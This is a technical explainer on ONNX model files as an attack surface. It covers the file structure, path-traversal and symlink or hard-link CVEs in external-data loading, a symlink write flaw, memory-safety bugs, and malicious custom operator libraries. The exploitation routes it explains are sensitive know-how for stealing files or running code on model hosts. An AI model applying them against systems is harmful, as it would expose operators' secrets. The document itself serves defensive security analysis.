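# ONNX model files as an attack surface: custom operators, graph edits and what a file reveals

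## What an ONNX file contains

Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) is an open file format for trained machine-learning models. An ONNX file stores a model as a graph of named operations, such as matrix multiplication, together with the numbers that training produced. A team can train a model in one framework, export it to ONNX and pass it to someone who runs it with different software on different hardware. Microsoft co-founded the project in 2017 to make machine-learning applications easier to build and deploy, and it is now part of the Linux Foundation. ONNX supports deep learning and older statistical methods. It focuses mainly on inference, the use of a finished model to compute outputs from new inputs.

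Because ONNX is an exchange format, the person who runs a model often did not build it. The recipient has to trust a file from elsewhere, and the supplier has handed over a working copy of a model it may want to keep secret.

### Format, library and runtime

Strictly speaking, ONNX refers to a specification and a software library. People often also use the name for ONNX Runtime, which is a separate Microsoft project.

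The ONNX specification consists of a prose document, *IR.md* (IR stands for intermediate representation), which defines what a model means, and a set of schema files, which define how it is encoded as bytes. The schema files use Protocol Buffers, or protobuf, a system for packing typed, numbered fields into a compact binary message. The specification leaves open how to run a model, so one program may interpret the graph and another may compile all of it to machine code.

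The library is a Python package called `onnx` with a C++ core. It reads and writes ONNX files and includes a checker that tests a model against the specification. It also has a converter between operator versions, a reference implementation that can execute a graph, and a shape-inference tool that works out the sizes of intermediate results without running the model.

Many organisations deploy ONNX Runtime as their engine, and the ONNX Runtime project lists Office, Azure and Bing among the products that rely on it. The runtime has its own code and version numbers, separate from those of the ONNX library. ONNX Runtime has reached 1.28.2, while the library has release notes for 1.22.0. A flaw in the library may be absent from the runtime, and updating one does not fix the other.

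### A toy model

Consider a small network that takes rows of three numbers and returns two scores for each row. The input X has shape [N,3], where N is however many rows the caller sends. The first layer multiplies X by a 3×4 weight matrix W1 and adds four biases, B1. A ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The second layer multiplies the result by a 4×2 matrix W2 and adds two biases, B2. In one line:

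S = max(0, X·W1 + B1)·W2 + B2

Each layer matches an ONNX operator exactly, so the whole network needs three nodes. *Gemm* (general matrix multiplication) computes Y = alpha·A′·B′ + beta·C, where A′ and B′ are the two input matrices, transposed if the node's attributes specify it. With alpha and beta set to 1 and no transposition, it multiplies the two matrices and adds the biases.

| Node | Operator | Inputs | Output | Output shape | Parameters |
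|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer1 | Gemm | X, W1, B1 | H | [N,4] | 12 + 4 = 16 |
| relu | Relu | H | A | [N,4] | 0 |
| layer2 | Gemm | A, W2, B2 | S | [N,2] | 8 + 2 = 10 |

The model's 26 parameters take up 104 bytes as 32-bit floating-point numbers, so names and other descriptive text could easily fill more of the file than the weights do.

### The stored structure

The outermost object in the file is the model. It holds the graph, the version numbers a program needs to decide whether it can run the graph, and descriptive fields: the name and version of the tool that wrote the file, a free-text description, and a list of key-value pairs called `metadata_props`. ONNX defines two standard keys, `model_author` and `model_license`, and developers can add others. Since version 10 of the format, individual graphs, functions and nodes can also carry such pairs. All of these are plain strings that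 whoever writes the file can set to anything.

The graph contains the list of nodes, the declared inputs and outputs, and the initializers. An initializer is a constant tensor (an array of numbers with a fixed type and shape) stored with the graph. The toy model's initializers are W1, B1, W2 and B2. If an initializer's name also appears in the list of graph inputs, its stored value is only a default, and a runtime may let the caller supply a different one. Values that callers should not change should therefore be listed only as initializers, as all four are in the toy model.

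Each node lists an operator, its inputs and its outputs. It can also have a name, which is used only for diagnostics. Nodes are connected only by matching strings. For example, the relu node reads H from layer1 because "H" appears in both relu's input field and layer1's output field. Output names must be unique within a graph, connections may not form a cycle, and each node must come after the nodes it depends on. Editing one string can reroute a computation without changing any of the 26 parameters.

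A node can also have attributes, which are constants fixed when the graph is built, such as Gemm's alpha and beta. An attribute may be a number, a string, a tensor or an entire graph. ONNX uses graph attributes to represent control flow. An If node runs one of its two subgraphs, depending on a Boolean input. Scan applies a subgraph to successive slices of a tensor. Loop repeats its subgraph, and ONNX's *Loop* describes two ways to stop the repetition, a maximum number of iterations and a condition that the subgraph recomputes on each pass. The maximum can be an input supplied at runtime, so the number of nodes in a file is a poor guide to how long the model will run.

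These subgraphs can read values from the surrounding graph without declaring those values as inputs. Someone who looks only at a Loop node's inputs may miss some of the values it uses.

An operator name such as Gemm has meaning only within a namespace called an operator domain. The empty domain holds the standard operators. Vendors and private developers use other domains, by convention named with a reversed internet name such as `com.example`. Operators from these domains are custom operators. For every domain it uses, the file declares an opset, which is a numbered version of the operators in that domain. The toy model needs only one declaration, for example version 13 of the empty domain. A program must support every operator in a declared opset or reject the model.

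Opset numbers rise quickly. *ONNX v1.21.0 Released* (Fehlner, 2026) announced opset 26 in April, with new operators for cumulative products and for reinterpreting a tensor's bits as another type. The next release added operators under opset 27. Existing operators also change. Gemm's first input had to be a matrix in version 13, but can be a tensor with one or more dimensions in version 29 (ONNX, *Gemm*). The toy model computes the same scores under both definitions, but a model that passes a three-dimensional tensor to Gemm is valid only under the newer one.

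The opset version is separate from the IR version, which numbers the file format. According to ONNX's *API Reference*, adding or modifying a structure raises the IR version, while adding, removing or modifying an operator raises the opset version. The supplier sets a third number, the model version, and ONNX only recommends how to use it.

A file can also define its own operators. A model-local function is a named, reusable subgraph that nodes call just as they call Gemm. The supplier of the toy model could wrap Gemm and Relu in a function called DenseRelu and replace the first two nodes with one. The file keeps functions in a list outside the main graph, so ONNX's *Introduction to the IR*, a guide to a Python toolkit for editing models, tells programmers to process both when an analysis concerns the whole model. A function's body is officially a default, and a runtime may run its own faster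 implementation of the operation instead of the nodes that a reviewer read in the file.

Since IR version 7, a file may also include two graphs for training, one that sets the weights to their starting values and another that performs a training step. A runtime built only for inference can ignore both, but anyone who opens the file can still read them.

Large models rarely fit in a single file. The checker fails on a model already loaded in memory if the model exceeds 2 GB, roughly half a billion 32-bit weights. The solution is to store tensor contents in a separate file, as external data. According to ONNX's *External Data*, each such tensor must have a location, which is a path relative to the folder that holds the model. It may also have the byte offset at which its data begins, the length of the data, and a SHA-1 checksum of the external file. The supplier of the model chooses the path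 that the recipient's machine opens, so an attacker could abuse it. Because the checksum is optional, a valid model may also contain nothing to show whether someone has swapped its weights file.

### From file to execution

Loading starts with the protobuf parser, which turns bytes into a model object and rejects malformed data. The parser accepts and keeps fields it does not recognise, so that older software can read newer files. A file can therefore hold data that the program reading it never uses or displays.

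The next step, checking, is optional. Loading a model does not call the checker, and unknown fields survive parsing, according to version 1.2 of the project's security assurance case, a document that sets out threats and defences (ONNX, August 2026). The February draft (ONNX, 2026) instead described every load as passing through validation and unknown fields as grounds for rejection. The August version is the one to rely on. It also describes the checker as a best-effort tool whose approval does not guarantee that every node obeys the specification.

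According to its documentation, ONNX Runtime checks that a model conforms to the ONNX specification when it opens the file, but someone can still construct a malicious model, for instance one that wastes memory or processor time. The documentation recommends inspecting models from untrusted sources and trying them in a safe environment before production. A model that follows every rule of the format may still compute something its recipient would never have agreed to run.

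The runtime then converts the stored graph into its own in-memory version and begins to rewrite it. ONNX Runtime groups these optimisations into three levels, all enabled by default. The basic level removes redundant nodes and performs constant folding, in which the runtime computes any part of the graph that depends only on stored constants once, in advance, and keeps the result. The toy model has nothing to fold because all three of its nodes depend on X. In other models, folding runs some operators during loading, before any user has supplied an input.

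Before execution, the runtime still has to find code for each node. In ONNX Runtime this code comes from execution providers, components that run parts of a graph on particular hardware. According to its architecture notes, the engine considers the available providers in a fixed order. It calls `GetCapability()` to find out which nodes each provider can handle, then assigns each provider the largest subgraphs it can take. The default provider comes last and takes the remaining nodes. All three toy nodes might go to a suitable accelerator as one block, but on a server without one they all go to the default provider. A custom operator needs an implementation that the host has already registered, usually in native code.

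The model runs only now, when the application passes in X. The kernels (the providers' implementations of individual operators) compute H, A and S in order, and the application receives S. By this point the graph in memory may differ considerably from the graph on disk, because the runtime has merged nodes, removed some and replaced others with precomputed constants.

### Comparison with pickle

Much of ONNX's reputation for safety comes from a comparison with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which many PyTorch model files use. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. Some of those instructions import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Loading a hostile pickle without restrictions can therefore run whatever commands its maker chose, with all the permissions of the Python process.

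An ONNX graph has no equivalent instruction. The specification defines a graph as a "side-effect-free computation", and a node can only name an operator. The recipient's machine must already have the code that implements that operator, or the operator must be built from others that the machine already implements.

That removes the easiest attack, but the programs that read the file are themselves native code with bugs. The notes for ONNX 1.22.0 list a fix for shape inference on convolution and pooling nodes, which could read past the end of a memory buffer when a weight tensor had the wrong number of dimensions. Another fix was for model-local functions that call each other in a circle, which could exhaust the program's stack. Both bugs were in code that handles a model before anyone runs it. Neither is as serious as a hostile pickle, which can run arbitrary commands, but they show that calling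 an ONNX file "only data" understates the risk, because complicated software has to interpret it.

### Parties and threats

Suppose a company trains the toy model to score loan applications and sells it to a bank. The company is the supplier. The bank is the recipient, and it has the file but not the training code, the training data or any view of the company's systems. The host is the bank's server, including its files, credentials and installed libraries. A loan applicant is a user, who supplies the three input numbers, receives two scores and normally never sees the file. An attacker may alter the file between the company and the bank.

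A supplier can be the attacker, in which case proof that the file arrived unaltered does not protect the bank. The bank may also be a threat to the company, since it could copy the model or try to work out what data went into it.

ONNX's draft of February 2026 lists six threats.

| Threat | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| T1: malicious model file that causes code execution | Critical | Medium |
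| T2: memory corruption while reading a model | High | Medium |
| T3: denial of service through a crafted model that exhausts resources during parsing | Medium | High |
| T4: supply-chain compromise through a malicious dependency or build | Critical | Low |
| T5: information disclosure through model inspection | Medium | Medium |
| T6: compromised packages on PyPI, the Python package index | High | Low |

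The project based the ratings on its own judgement and used no standard threat-modelling template. T1, T2 and T3 concern a hostile file. T4 and T6 concern the `onnx` software, so they matter even to someone who opens only trustworthy models. T5 is the only threat in which the recipient can be the attacker, harming the supplier by learning what the file reveals. The draft offers no defence against T5 within the format and leaves encryption to users.

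The draft excludes inference engines and execution providers, and names ONNX Runtime as an example. When ONNX Runtime runs the model, everything from graph optimisation onwards in the path above is therefore out of scope. The list also has no entry for a well-formed model deliberately built to give wrong answers. Suppose someone rewires the toy model so that one particular input always earns a high score. This corrupts no memory and runs no foreign code, and none of the six threats describes this attack on the bank.

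The August version replaces the six threats with three scenarios: a malicious model file, a supply chain compromise, and external data references that point to files outside the model's folder. The ONNX project now aims for memory safety when its tools parse, validate or convert an untrusted file. It puts resource exhaustion out of scope and leaves users to guard against it. The project does not yet consider its reference implementation safe for production use on untrusted inputs. The list no longer includes disclosure through model inspection, although the August document describes no new measure to stop a recipient from reading the graph and its weights.

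## Loading a file that points to other files

### How a tensor finds its bytes

When a large model keeps its weights as external data, the graph holds a short entry for each tensor. The entry's `location` names the file, and its `offset` and `length` specify which bytes in that file belong to the tensor, so hundreds of tensors can share one file.

The toy model is far too small to need this, but its 104 bytes make the arithmetic easy to follow. If the supplier moved all four initializers into a file called `toy.data`, the entries could look like this:

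| Tensor | Shape | location | offset | length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 3×4 | toy.data | 0 | 48 |
| B1 | 4 | toy.data | 48 | 16 |
| W2 | 4×2 | toy.data | 64 | 32 |
| B2 | 2 | toy.data | 96 | 8 |

HiddenLayer's *Path sanitization bypass leading to arbitrary read* (2024), an advisory from an AI security company, reproduces the Python function that older versions of the ONNX library used to follow such entries. The function joined the location to the path of the model's folder, opened the file at that path, moved to the offset, read the given number of bytes and stored them in the tensor's `raw_data` field. If the entry had no length, the function read to the end of the file.

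No step in that sequence checks whether the bytes are weights. Any four bytes form a valid 32-bit pattern, so text loads as easily as numbers. If a location pointed to a text file containing the word "pass", the tensor would hold a number near 1.9 × 10³¹, and anyone who obtained that number could convert it back into the word.

### Ways out of the model's folder

The location should be a relative path that stays inside the model's folder. The simplest way to leave that folder is a parent segment, `..`, which means "the folder above". For a model in `models/loan`, the location `../notes.txt` leads to `models/notes.txt`. An absolute path starts from the top of the disk instead of the model's folder. Both are plain text in the ONNX file, so a reviewer who prints the locations can spot them.

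Links are harder to spot because the ONNX file itself can contain a harmless-looking location such as `toy.data`, while that name on the recipient's disk is a link to another file's contents. A symbolic link is a small entry on the disk that holds the path of another file, and a program that opens the link normally gets that other file. A hard link is a second name for a file's contents. It holds no path, and neither name is the original, so it looks like a regular file. However, the operating system counts each file's names, and a count above one shows that the file has a hard link.

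### Repairs to reading

CVE-2022-25882 is the oldest flaw in the series (a CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities). An attacker who controlled only the model file could give it a location outside the model's folder, making the victim's machine read any file the loading program had permission to open. ONNX 1.13.0 fixed the flaw, according to *CVE-2022-25882* (2023), an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software.

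The repair removed slashes and dots from the start of each location. The developers described the method as very basic in a code comment, and HiddenLayer found two ways past it. A path could enter a subfolder and then climb out, because the repair did not remove parent segments from the middle of a path. An attacker who ships a folder of weights with the model knows that subfolder's name in advance. Absolute Windows paths also got through.

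This bypass, CVE-2024-27318, again allowed a model file to read arbitrary files, with at most a subfolder needed beside it. HiddenLayer found the flaw in versions 1.4.0 to 1.15.0, and Enginsight's *CVE-2024-27318* lists all versions before 1.16.0 as vulnerable.

The next group of flaws involved symbolic links. By 2026 the library had a path check in C++ that rejected absolute paths, simplified the rest and refused any that still contained parent segments (".."). It then tested whether the path led to an existing regular file. As GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) explains, the standard C++ function for that test follows symbolic links, so the check approved links to regular files anywhere on the disk.

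Two CVEs, CVE-2026-27489 and CVE-2026-34447, cover this mistake. For both, the attacker needs a symbolic link in the model's folder and a model that refers to it, and the contents of the link's target end up in a tensor. Corgea's *onnx Vulnerable to Path Traversal via Symlink* describes a likely route, in which the attacker sends a compressed archive containing the model and the link, and the victim unpacks it. Linux presents the environment variables of running processes as files, so the link can expose those too, and many services keep passwords there. ONNX 1.21.0 fixed both CVEs.

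The same release fixed CVE-2026-34446, which concerns hard links. The attacker needs a hard link in the model's folder that points to a sensitive file, which the library again reads into a tensor. According to OSV's *GHSA-cmw6-hcpp-c6jp* (2026), the validator checked for symbolic links but did not check the link count. Corgea calls the symbolic-link check ineffective.

### A flaw in writing

A bad read exposes a secret. A bad write changes the victim's machine, and the change remains after the program ends.

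CVE-2026-49114 is a flaw in the function that saves tensors to a data file. According to *VA-26-233-01* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the function built a path from the model's location field, checked whether a file was there, then opened the path for writing without refusing links. An attacker who could write to the folder where the victim saves a model could plant a symbolic link there in advance. The victim's program would then append data to the link's target, if the victim had permission to write to it.

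CISA's examples of targets are application settings, files that schedule jobs and the file that lists which keys may log in to an account. Damaging the application settings could break a service. Changing the job files or the key list could let the attacker run commands later, which a flaw that only allows reading files does not do directly.

Version 1.21.0 also fixed this flaw, but the warning took months to finalize. On 1 April, GitLab's *GHSA-q56x-g2fj-4rj6* (2026) described the flaw tentatively, without a CVE number, and listed a possible additional weakness in how the function validated Windows paths. CISA published its advisory on 21 August.

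### Where the bytes end up

After a read, the secret is in the memory of the victim's program. ONNX's core library has no network access, according to the project's August 2026 assurance case, so loading the model does not send the secret anywhere. The attacker needs another way to collect it.

The most direct way for a file's contents to leak is through the model's output. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Tract-Onnx package* (2026) describes the same path flaw in tract, a separate engine for ONNX models, and warns that the file's contents can end up in the inference results. In the loan example, a dishonest supplier who could also query the bank's service might recover some of those contents from the scores. Returning only two scores per request would limit the leak, but the supplier designs the graph and may have declared more outputs. The bank should question any output that doesn't change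 with the input.

The bytes can also leave inside a model. Suppose a website converts uploaded models to another format and returns the new files. If it loads the external data and stores it in the new file, the person who uploaded the model gets the secret back as a weight. Logs that print tensors and crash reports that include memory can also expose the secret. If the bank runs the model on a closed network and nobody outside sees its outputs, the supplier obtains nothing, even though the library has read a file it should not have.

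### How severe the flaws are

Raters disagree widely on how severe these flaws are. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and gives higher scores to attacks that work across a network and need no action from the victim. For CVE-2024-27318, HiddenLayer assumed a local attack, while the US standards institute NIST, whose score Enginsight lists, assumed a network attack. GitHub rated the hard-link flaw as a local attack, but Cybersecurity Help's *Path traversal in onnx* (2026) treats the attacker as remote.

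| Flaw | Score as a network attack | Score as a local attack | Needed besides the model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-25882 | 7.5 | – | Nothing |
| CVE-2024-27318 | 7.5 | 5.5 | At most a subfolder, which can ship with the model |
| CVE-2026-27489 and CVE-2026-34447 | 8.7 | 5.5 | A symbolic link in the model's folder |
| CVE-2026-34446 | Medium | 4.7 | A hard link on the victim's disk |
| CVE-2026-49114 | – | 7.1 | Write access to the folder where the victim saves |
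| GHSA-538c-55jv-c5g9 (malformed offset and length entries) | 8.6 | – | Nothing |

The symbolic-link flaw has the widest gap between severity scores. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) rates it 8.7, assuming a network attack that requires no action from the victim. The other entry for the flaw, CVE-2026-34447, rates it 5.5, assuming a local attack that requires a user to act. The scores use different versions of CVSS, but the difference in assumptions matters more. The lower score better fits ordinary use, where someone has to unpack an archive and load the model, while the higher one fits a service that does both automatically with files that strangers upload.

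Under CVSS 3.1, an attack counts as local when the victim opens a malicious document, even if the document arrived by email. A local rating for a malicious model therefore does not mean that the attacker needs an account on the victim's machine. CVE-2026-49114 does require that kind of access, because somebody has to place the link in the victim's folder.

The hard-link advisory overstates the risk when it says that a single malicious model is enough to steal secrets. An ONNX file cannot contain a hard link, so a person or program has to create one on the victim's disk, on the same file system as the secret. The advisory's own rating, which is for a local attack of high complexity, reflects this better than its text does. Cybersecurity Help rates the attack as remote, but it also assumes that special conditions are in place.

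Cybersecurity Help rates the suspected Windows path weakness in the save function as remotely exploitable and High severity, but notes that the weakness was not fully verified in the advisory. Until someone confirms the flaw, that rating is weak evidence of the risk.

CISA's triage of the write flaw records that a proof of concept exists, that attackers cannot easily automate the attack and that the technical impact is partial. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) shows the same assessment for the symbolic-link read. The Linux distribution Debian treats the write flaw as minor, and Debian's *CVE-2026-49114* still listed its ONNX 1.12.0, 1.17.0 and 1.20.0 packages as vulnerable. Someone who installs ONNX from Debian's packages may therefore be running code that predates every link-related fix.

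### The library's current path checks

ONNX's *External Data Security*, a guide for the library's maintainers, describes four defences that now apply when the library reads a data file:

1. The library resolves the full path, including every link and parent segment along the way, and checks that the result is still inside the model's folder.
2. It rejects the path if the last part is a symbolic link, even one that stays inside the folder.
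3. It opens the file in a way that refuses links, and verifies what it has opened.
4. It rejects a file with more than one hard link before opening it.

The defences overlap on purpose. For example, resolving the full path already catches most symbolic links, but the separate test for them gives a clearer error message. The rules can also reject harmless set-ups, such as a download cache that uses links to avoid storing the same weights twice.

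When a program checks a path before opening it, an attacker can swap the file between the two steps. The program may check `toy.data` and find an ordinary file, then follow a link that the attacker has since put in its place. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race, and a stricter check beforehand does not remove it.

On Linux 5.6 and later, the library closes the gap by having the operating system check and open the path in a single operation, so an attacker can't swap the file in between. The system doesn't follow any links or leave the starting folder. Recent versions of FreeBSD and macOS offer a similar feature. On older Unix-like systems, the library opens the file without following a link at the end of the path, then compares the file's identity number with that of the file at the approved path. If someone has swapped the file, the numbers differ and the library stops before reading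 any data. The library makes a comparable check on Windows.

When writing, the library skips the early tests for symbolic and hard links because the data file may not exist yet. It relies instead on the resolved path and the secure opening. The checker tests paths but never opens the data file, so a file that passes could still be swapped later. According to ONNX, its test suite skips the link tests on Windows, so there is less evidence that the link protections work there.

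ONNX 1.21.0 is the minimum version for avoiding the link flaws. Version 1.22.0 is safer because, according to its release notes, it also fixes a race condition in opening external data.

All of these defences protect only files outside the model's folder. If the bank keeps a password file next to the model, a location can refer to it without leaving the folder. Keeping each untrusted model in its own folder removes that risk.

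### A small file that claims petabytes

The GitHub advisory GHSA-538c-55jv-c5g9 (CVE-2026-34445) concerns the other fields in an external-data entry. The library used to copy every field onto a Python object without checking that the name was a known field or that the value made sense. The attacker needs only a model file, with no link and no access to the victim's machine, and the attack takes effect as soon as the victim loads the model.

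Memory exhaustion is the best-supported consequence. According to OSV's *GHSA-538c-55jv-c5g9* (2026), an attacker could set the length to 9 petabytes, and the program would crash or freeze trying to reserve that much memory. The data file itself could hold only 1 KB, in which case the claimed length would be almost nine trillion times its real size.

The advisory also warns that a negative offset could expose parts of a file that the program should not read. According to ONNX, however, a negative offset makes Python raise an error, while a negative length makes it read to the end of the file. Attackers could also overwrite fields that Python reserves for an object's internal workings, which could cause the program to treat the object as the wrong type. Other invented fields had no effect at the time because no code used them. GitHub's score of 8.6 mainly reflects the crash, and Red Hat scores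 the flaw lower, at 7.3, according to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-34445* (2026).

The library now accepts only five field names: `location`, `offset`, `length`, `checksum` and `basepath`. It warns about any other name and ignores it. Offsets and lengths must be whole numbers of zero or more. Just before reading, the library also compares them with the actual size of the data file:

offset ≤ file size, and offset + length ≤ file size

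With a data file of 1,024 bytes, the toy model's W1 passes because 0 + 48 is less than 1,024. A claim of 9 petabytes fails, and the library stops before it reserves any memory for the tensor. This last check matters most because it runs when the data is read. It still applies if an attacker builds the model with other tools to avoid the earlier checks on the fields, as long as the victim loads the data with the library.

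OSV lists 1.21.0 as the first fixed version, but the release notes for 1.22.0 list the same change. A data file that really is enormous still passes the size check, so the fix does not prevent every form of resource exhaustion.

The size check also does not confirm that a tensor has enough data. W1 needs 48 bytes, but an entry with a length of 40 would still fit inside the file. *ONNX check_model Consistency Gaps* (2026), an unreviewed report on Hugging Face, found that the checker in version 1.21.0 accepted external tensors whose data was shorter than their declared shape required. Such a model passes validation and fails only in whatever program uses it next.

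### The same problem in ONNX Runtime

ONNX Runtime reads external data with its own code, so the library's repairs do not protect it. Aikido, a security company, found that versions 1.21.0 to 1.24.0 of the runtime did not confine external data to the model's folder. A model file alone could make the runtime read from an absolute path or one with parent segments (`..`), much as in the library's 2022 flaw. Version 1.24.1 fixed this. The version numbers are easy to confuse because library release 1.21.0 fixed the link flaws, while runtime release 1.21.0 is the first in Aikido's affected range.

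That repair did not cover every case. An application can pass a model to ONNX Runtime as bytes in memory, and the runtime may then have no record of the folder the model came from. ONNX Runtime's *Fix validation for external data paths for models loaded from bytes* closed a gap that allowed paths with parent segments (`..`) when the application had not set a folder. ONNX Runtime's *Validate sparse tensor external file paths* added the missing path check for sparse tensors, which store only selected values and their positions.

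The execution provider for TensorRT, Nvidia's inference software, had another gap. One of its functions restores weights to a compiled model that was stored without them. The function had an option to check paths, but ONNX Runtime's *Fix path traversal in TensorRT EP RefitEngine* found that the option was deliberately turned off in most of the production code that used the function. A bank could therefore have had a sound path check in its runtime and still been exposed on servers that used this provider.

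### Memory errors and fuzzing

Some hostile models exploit bugs in the native code that handles the graph, which requires no second file. Aikido reported two such bugs in ONNX Runtime in early 2026.

The first affects Clip, an operator that limits numbers to a range. If the tensor for the lower limit was empty, ONNX Runtime tried to use data that did not exist and crashed while optimising the graph, before the model received any input. Aikido (2026) lists versions 1.23.0 to 1.24.0 as affected and 1.24.1 as the fix.

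Aikido's *onnxruntime-c is vulnerable to Out-of-bound read* (2026) describes an error in ArrayFeatureExtractor, an operator that picks elements from an array by position. The code rejected positions that were too high but accepted negative ones, so a position of −10 made it read memory before the start of the array. If a model takes the position from its input, an ordinary user who has never touched the file can trigger the error. Version 1.24.2 fixed the error.

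A third report, OSV's *CVE-2026-14647* (2026), describes an out-of-bounds read in shape inference for convolution and pooling. It lists the component as "onnxruntime", but the source file it identifies belongs to the ONNX library, so updating only the runtime package would not fix the bug.

The library's converter between opset versions had similar errors. When it converted Gemm from opset 7 to opset 6, it assumed that each matrix had two dimensions, and read past the end of the shape if one did not. This could cause a crash, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63632* (2026). The converter could also crash on an Upsample node with no inputs, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-44512* (2026). ONNX 1.22.0 fixed both errors. Sources again differ on whether the attack is "local". GitHub rates the Upsample crash as local, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44512* describes the same attack as the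 work of a remote attacker who supplies a model.

The reported effects are crashes and reads of unintended memory. In a service that loads models from many customers, one malformed file can crash the process that serves everyone else.

Developers often find such errors by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones break it. In February 2026 ONNX recorded its fuzzing as "not yet" done. By August the project described it as at an early stage, with test programs for the model loader, checker, shape inference, version converter and external-data code. The external-data tests cover links, unknown fields and the limits on offset and length, where the flaws of 2026 appeared. The tests do not yet cover the reference implementation. The list of test programs shows only which code the project can fuzz, since a test program finds errors only while someone runs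 it.

ONNX Runtime's *[Fuzzer] Add two new ORT libfuzzer (Linux clang support for now)* added two fuzzers, one that works on raw bytes and one that works with the protobuf structure. The second is useful because the parser rejects most random bytes immediately, while a well-formed message with strange contents can reach the code that runs after parsing.

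## Custom operators and runtime extensions

Fuzzing can test the code that ONNX and ONNX Runtime ship. A model may also use operators that neither project wrote, in which case the recipient must load someone else's native code to run it.

Suppose the loan company adds a fourth node to the toy model. The node takes the scores S and returns adjusted scores T, also of shape [N,2]. Its operator name is `Calibrate`, its domain is `com.example`, and it has one numeric attribute, `strength`. The ONNX standard has no such operator, so the bank needs a separate implementation.

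### From a name to an implementation

The runtime starts from the node's domain and operator name, and the opset version that the model declares for that domain. ONNX identifies an operator by its domain, its name and its `since_version`, the opset version that introduced the current definition, and writes this identifier as, for example, `com.acme.FastConv:3`. The declared version may be higher than the operator's `since_version`. If the company introduced Calibrate in version 1 of its domain and the file declares version 3, the node refers to `com.example.Calibrate:1`, unless version 2 or 3 changed the operator.

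This identity specifies what the operator should compute, but not which code computes it. ONNX treats an operator as a contract between the model's author and the software that runs the model, and leaves the choice of implementation outside the specification.

A runtime also cannot look up the definition of Calibrate. The specification allows for machine-readable documents that describe the operators in each domain, but the ONNX project knows of no implementation that processes them. The library that contains the operator's code also supplies its description. According to ONNX Runtime's *Custom operators*, a developer writes a class that gives the operator's name, the execution provider it runs on, and the number and types of its inputs and outputs.

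If the host has no implementation, the runtime has to reject the model. ONNX Runtime's *Creating custom operators using Python functions* explains that the runtime needs a custom operator's description at loading time, so the bank would see the failure before it scored any applicants. But if the file also defined Calibrate as a model-local function made of standard operators, the runtime could use that definition instead of a library.

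A model can use some operators from non-standard domains without an extra library. An ordinary installation of ONNX Runtime includes a set of unofficial operators, called contrib operators.

### What the node carries and what the library carries

An ordinary custom-operator node contains names, attributes and connections to other nodes. The operator's native code comes from a library that the host loads, and this code runs with the host process's privileges.

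Creating a node in a new domain is easy, but *Extend ONNX, extend runtime*, a guide to ONNX conversion, calls implementing it the difficult part. Exporting an unsupported PyTorch operation to ONNX produces a node with the right name, but the developer still has to add a description and a kernel to the runtime, according to ONNX Runtime.

For a shared library (a `.dll` file on Windows or a `.so` file on Linux), loading goes as follows:

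1. The application gives ONNX Runtime the library's path.
2. The library enters the process, and ONNX Runtime calls its `RegisterCustomOps` function, which adds the library's operators to the settings for a session.
3. The application opens the model with those settings. For each matching node, the library creates a kernel, which can read the node's attributes.
4. Each time the model runs, ONNX Runtime calls the kernel's `Compute` function with the input tensors.

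The library's code is already running at step 2, before ONNX Runtime opens the model. This interface doesn't restrict that code to working on tensors. The library can read customer records or open network connections if the bank's process can, even if no node in the model calls it.

A custom operator can also store data between runs, although the specification describes an inference model as a stateless function, apart from any random-number generation. The ONNX Runtime documentation suggests managing state by wrapping a standard convolution in a custom operator that stores inputs and outputs. Such an operator in the loan model could hold one applicant's figures while the bank scores the next.

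### How the library reaches the host

| Route | Who chooses the library | Who can use its operators |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | The developer | Sessions that use the same settings |
| ONNX Runtime Extensions | The developer, by installing and registering a package | Sessions that use the same settings |
| Triton, for an ONNX model | Whoever writes the model's configuration | That model |
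| Triton, for TensorRT or PyTorch models | Whoever starts the server | All models of that framework |
| Library shipped beside the model | The supplier, if the recipient follows the instructions | Depends on how the recipient registers it |

ONNX Runtime Extensions is a separate package of operators for preparing inputs and processing outputs. It covers images, audio and text, including the tokenizers that turn text into numbers for a language model. After the developer installs the package, the application must register it by passing the location of its library to ONNX Runtime. The ONNX Runtime documentation covers this for Python, C++, C# and Java.

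Triton is NVIDIA's server software for running models. To load a custom operator library for an ONNX model, an administrator puts the library's path in the `op_library_filename` field of the model's configuration, according to NVIDIA's *Custom Operations*. Triton keeps the configuration with the model in a shared repository, so a supplier who delivers a ready-made model folder can set this field too. If the bank copies the folder to its server without checking the configuration, the supplier has chosen which native code the server loads. A review of the `.onnx` file would miss this, because the field is in another file.

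A supplier can ship a library with a model without any special feature, by putting both in an archive with installation notes or in a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. OffSecML, a public wiki of attack techniques against machine-learning systems, describes a custom operator for ONNX Runtime that creates files on the target machine. The wiki describes the operator as hard to deploy remotely because it relies on a shared library, and recommends delivering it in a container. The difficult part of the attack is getting the library onto the host, and the model file does not help with that.

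### Hostile code, flawed code and clashing names

If the library is malicious, the model serves mainly to get it installed. The bank installs the library because the loan model can't run without the Calibrate operator. The graph and weights could be entirely harmless, in which case even a perfect inspection of the ONNX file would find only an unfamiliar operator name.

The model file matters more when the operator library is buggy rather than malicious, because whoever writes the file chooses the attributes and decides which tensors reach the operator. For example, the sample kernel in ONNX Runtime's own teaching example adds two tensors, X and Y. It gives the output the same shape as X, then reads a number from each input for every position in the output. A comment states the assumption that the input shapes match, but the code never checks it. If a model passed 1,000 numbers as X and a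 single number as Y, the kernel would read 999 numbers, or 3,996 bytes, past the end of Y. It might crash, or it might add whatever it found in memory to the output.

If a developer copied the example into a product, the operator would be harmless until someone supplied a hostile model. If the two tensors came from the model's inputs, an ordinary user might trigger the bug without modifying the file.

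Larger libraries have more room for such mistakes. ONNX Runtime Extensions includes OpenCV for images, SentencePiece for text, the RE2 pattern matcher and a JSON parser. These are established projects, but a model that uses them passes data to native code outside ONNX Runtime's own kernels.

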